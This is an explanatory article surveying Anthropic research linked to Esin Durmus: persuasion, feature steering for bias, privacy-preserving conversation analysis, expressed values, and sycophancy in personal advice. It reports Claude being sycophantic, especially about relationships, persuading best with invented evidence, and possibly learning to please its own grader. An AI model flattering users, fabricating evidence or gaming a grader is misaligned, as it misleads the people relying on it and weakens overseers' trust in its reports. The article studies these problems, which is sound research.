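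Later experiments tested political conversations with a chatbot instead of single messages. Training after a model's initial learning from text raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting raised it by as much as 27%. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. This later training is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the improvement between Claude generations in 2024. The weaker effect of tailoring also complicates the idea in Durmus's dissertation of fitting arguments to their readers, since knowing someone's politics may help a researcher predict their vote without helping a chatbot change it.

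The chatbots persuaded people largely by producing a lot of relevant information quickly, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In 2024, Claude had likewise persuaded readers most when it was free to invent its evidence. Other researchers now avoid relying on self-reported opinions by asking questions with correct answers and measuring whether an AI's arguments make people's answers more or less accurate.

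### Adjusting features inside Claude

Durmus returned to stereotypes with Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), for which she and 15 colleagues tried to reduce bias from inside the model.

While a language model processes text, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Anthropic's researchers had found patterns in these numbers, called features, that tend to appear with particular subjects. One appeared with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, Claude 3 Sonnet began talking about the bridge. Steering means adding or subtracting a fixed amount of a feature while the model runs, without retraining it.

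Durmus and her colleagues steered 29 features related to bias and politics, one at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as usual on tests of general and medical knowledge. Outside that range its accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

Within the safe range, they measured nine kinds of bias using BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Two features, which they had labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" and "Neutrality and impartiality", reduced bias in all nine categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy.

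With 29 features and nine categories, a few reductions would occur by chance. Chance does not easily explain why two features with related labels both lowered every score, but an overall fall of 3% is small.

Other features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views raised the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration raised them by only 3.9%. The labels describe the text in which a feature appears, and Anthropic points out that this may not match the effect of strengthening the feature.

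In the same study's preliminary tests on abortion and immigration, rewording the prompt worked about as well as steering and was about as well targeted. This is the strongest argument against steering, which takes a lot of computing power and so needs to do better than prompting to be worth using. The bias tests were also all multiple-choice, so some of the doubts about GlobalOpinionQA apply to them. Later that year, *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024) reported similar practical trade-offs from using features to make a different model refuse harmful requests.

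### Asking the public

Durmus also had a smaller part in two projects on public input. She lists herself as third of nine authors on *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), which discusses using language models with Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. She was fifth of seven on *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), for which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues used Polis to gather principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. Pourdavood notes that the resulting model showed less bias in tests than one trained on researchers' principles. Because the project consulted only people living in the United States, it did little to address the national imbalance that GlobalOpinionQA had measured.

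## Claude's values in real conversations, and her present role

Durmus's opinion polls, persuasion experiment and steering tests all used questions written by researchers, so they couldn't show how Claude behaves when people bring it their own problems. In *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of the Societal Impacts team for The Verge, Hayden Field (2025) writes that the team relied on testing before release around the time of Claude's launch in March 2023. Thousands, and later millions, of people then started using Claude, and the team had no way to tell what they were using it for.

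Testing before release is necessary but finds only the problems people think to look for, so the team built a tool for studying real use. Most of Durmus's later work at Anthropic depends on that tool.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Employees could not have read millions of messages a day, and many were private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that has Claude read them instead. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Durmus was the fourth of the paper's 21 authors, and Field credits Miles McCain, a research engineer, with building the tool.

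Suppose a user asks how to tell her sister that she can't afford to come to her wedding. The tool works in five steps:

1. Claude reads the conversation and answers a question that a researcher has written, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. Here the answer might be "help with a family disagreement about money".
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A method called k-means then sorts the answers into groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest of a set number of centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
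3. The tool drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, then checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.
4. The tool arranges the groups under broader headings, such as "Personal advice".
5. Researchers browse the titles, descriptions and totals, but never see the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also found a real network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. Such a network is hard to spot by checking conversations one at a time.

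An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. But the tool has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by outside researchers, is about extracting private information from its output. The same year, Anthropic gave a lab at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from data the company was about to publish. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the lab identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project.

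Durmus co-wrote the first paper of the Anthropic Economic Index, which used the tool to study how people use Claude at work. The team has also published a study based on interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users.

### Values in the Wild

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines which values Claude expresses in ordinary use. An expressed value is a consideration about what is good or right that a model states or shows in a reply. The term implies nothing about inner experience. Saffron Huang led the project. Durmus worked on the design, experiments and analysis, managed the timeline and contributed significantly to the writing.

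Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Many requests leave little room for values, so a small Claude model rated how subjective each conversation was on a four-level scale. The levels were purely objective (naming the capital of France), mostly objective (explaining photosynthesis), mostly subjective (planning a two-week trip to Italy), and purely subjective (deciding whether to become a vegetarian). They kept the two subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

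Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in each set of replies, in one to four words each. If a user complains that a job doesn't suit them, for instance, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which would count as "personal agency", or using the job to learn new skills, which would count as "professional growth".

This produced 3,307 different values. Huang and colleagues used k-means clustering and some manual editing to sort them into 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (about knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. The most common values were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of the subjective conversations, and "professionalism", in 22.9%, as you would expect of an assistant often used for work. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

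Claude also classified how its replies treated the user's values. The published percentages cover all subjective conversations, including the 35.7% in which the user showed no values. The last column shows the percentages recalculated without those conversations.

| Response to the user's values | All subjective conversations (%) | Only where the user showed values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2 | 43.9 |
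| Mild support | 14.5 | 22.6 |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Reframing | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| Mild resistance | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Strong resistance | 3.0 | 4.7 |

When users showed values, Claude supported those values about two-thirds of the time. Reframing, which means accepting the user's concern but offering another way to look at it, was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance was most typical when users wanted harmful or explicit material. Under the instructions, every refusal counted as strong resistance, so that row probably reflects forbidden requests more than moral disagreement.

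In 20.1% of the supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues left open whether this was a suitable response or sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise a user more than the facts warrant.

### Sycophancy in personal advice

The team measured sycophancy directly a year later. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen, Durmus and 22 colleagues sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users left about 639,000 conversations. In about 38,000 of them (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of this smaller group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

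Claude graded the replies on whether they showed a willingness to disagree, kept to a position when challenged, gave praise in proportion and were frank. One failure was agreeing that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them, based only on the user's account. Another was helping a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all the guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The team chose to work on relationships because far more people asked about them than about spirituality. By these percentages, about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic conversations were about relationships.

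The team found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback explains very little of the sycophancy in relationship conversations, because a rate nine points higher in six more conversations per hundred adds only about half a point to the overall rate. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, the bigger cause is probably something else, such as Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel.

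To reduce the problem, the team wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users criticised Claude's first answer or gave a lot of one-sided detail. During training, the new model wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

The team then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on relationships, and the rate also fell across guidance on all topics.

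This doesn't prove that the new training data caused the drop. Much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't make a causal claim without a comparison. The obvious comparison would be a second Opus 4.7 trained identically except for the relationship conversations. The improvement in other areas may have come from lessons about relationships carrying over, or from an unrelated change that made the model less sycophantic about everything. The choice of test conversations may also favour the newer models, because earlier versions had already failed on them and a new model won't necessarily fail in the same places.

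Nor could the team see whether anyone took the advice, or even changed their mind, which the persuasion experiment had at least measured.

### Comparing models and languages

A list of 3,307 values is too long for comparing models. For Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, Matt Kearney, Durmus and their colleagues merged values with similar meanings into 339 groups. They took 309,815 subjective conversations, divided about equally among three Claude models and 20 languages, and had Claude mark which groups were present in each one.

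They then looked for values that tend to occur together. Replies that Claude labelled "warm" were often also "encouraging", and less often "rigorous". A statistical method turned such patterns into four axes, each a line with one set of values at either end:

- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour (being open about uncertainty) or execution (producing a polished, confident result)

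A reply can be both warm and rigorous, but more of one usually goes with less of the other.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values. If the 339 groups varied equally and independently, any four axes would capture only a little over 1%, so the patterns are real. But the axes miss the other 85%, so a model's position on them is a very incomplete description of the model.

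The differences between models are also small. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's values, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A user might not notice this in one conversation, but it could matter over millions of conversations.

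Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is. These differences are compatible with the weak effect of translation in the 2023 opinion study, because Claude can treat users differently without changing its opinions.

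The team doesn't know why Claude's responses differ between languages. Claude may have had less training text in some of them, or it may be following local habits of conversation. Some of the difference may be desirable if it comes from local habits, but a Hindi speaker with a bad business plan still needs to be told what is wrong with it.

### Claude as its own judge

The most serious objection to all three studies is that they use Claude to judge what its own replies express. Huang and colleagues concede that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasised it. They add that Claude may also be better at recognising the principles behind its own replies.

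They had six people check Claude's labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels for Claude's values and 90.0% of those for its type of response. These results are encouraging, but the test was not very hard. Reviewers saw Claude's reasoning when they judged whether its labels were reasonable, and nobody measured how often they agreed with one another.

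Small differences in instructions can also change the totals a lot. Claude found user values in 45.1% of conversations when it had to list only those stated explicitly, and in 64.3% when another question let it include those strongly implied. Both figures are defensible, but readers need to know the instructions to interpret them.

The true rate of sycophancy could be well above or below 9%. Claude might be too lenient with replies that resemble its own. It might also be too harsh, since Anthropic warns outside researchers that Claude tends to exaggerate when it describes problems and may call ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". That warning applies mainly to free-form descriptions, and the guidance study used a safer method, a classifier with set criteria. But the tool's published accuracy comes from sorting conversations by topic and doesn't cover judgements of Claude's behaviour.

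Comparisons are more reliable than totals as long as the judge makes the same mistakes on both sides. That is plausible for relationships and careers, but less so for Hindi and Russian, since Claude may recognise warmth more readily in one language than in another. In the retraining, Claude graded both the practice replies and the final test, so the new models may partly have learned what a Claude grader scores highly.

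Another of Durmus's papers suggests how much the choice of judge can matter. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), on which Durmus is last author, used the 3,307 values to generate more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

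The researchers then had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether OpenAI's models had followed OpenAI's own published rules. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three together scored 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the same rules differently. Having another company's model relabel a sample of the public or user-submitted conversations would be an easy way to find out how far the values studies depend on Claude.

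### Her role on the team

Deep Ganguli started the Societal Impacts team on his own, and Durmus was his first hire. When the team began working with Huang's nonprofit on public input in 2023, its members were Ganguli, Durmus and Alex Tamkin. By December 2025 it had nine people, in a company of more than 2,000. In 2026 it became part of the Anthropic Institute, the company's organisation for studying how powerful AI will affect society. Matt Botvinick, one of the Institute's founding hires, leads its work on AI and the rule of law and co-wrote the July study.

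Both 2026 studies list Durmus last, directly after Ganguli. In computer science, the last author is often the senior researcher who supervised the work. The order looks deliberate, because much of each list is roughly alphabetical and her name would otherwise come near the front. But neither post explains the order, and it doesn't establish her job title. In December 2025 Field still called her a research scientist, the title she had joined with.

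She told Field that hers is "one of the most collaborative teams" at Anthropic and works especially closely with the safeguards, alignment and policy teams. When asked about motivation in an industry with very high salaries, she said that a healthy culture and building safe AI that benefits everyone come "before anything, including a lot of money".

### Can the team publish bad news?

Anthropic has to approve the team's work, and it now has a lot of money at stake in what people think of Claude. Field wasn't allowed to see the team's desks, and public relations staff stayed with her throughout the visit. Ganguli told her that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the company's leaders. McCain said he was surprised by how open they could be about where Anthropic's safety systems fell short.

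Statements employees make in front of their company's press officers are weak evidence, and their publications are better. The team has reported that Anthropic's automated checks missed a spam network, and that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of its conversations about relationships. But both reports also described what Anthropic had done about the problem, and readers can't know about unpublished findings. A harder test would be whether the team publishes a damaging result when Anthropic has no solution to announce.

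A pilot programme partly addressed the worry. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, describes how research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude. The groups could otherwise publish what they liked, and Anthropic released the same data to the public. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude tasks with real consequences in more than half of the conversations it studied. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

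This is much more independence than outside researchers usually get from an AI company, but Anthropic still chose groups it already knew and trusted, ran the tool for them and paid for the runs. Its Societal Impacts team had the final say over which data to share. In each study, the team edited or removed less than 5% of the groups of conversations, mainly those that described ways around Claude's safeguards.

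The pilot also relied on Claude to answer the researchers' questions about the conversations, which the researchers couldn't read to check its answers. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's real traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.
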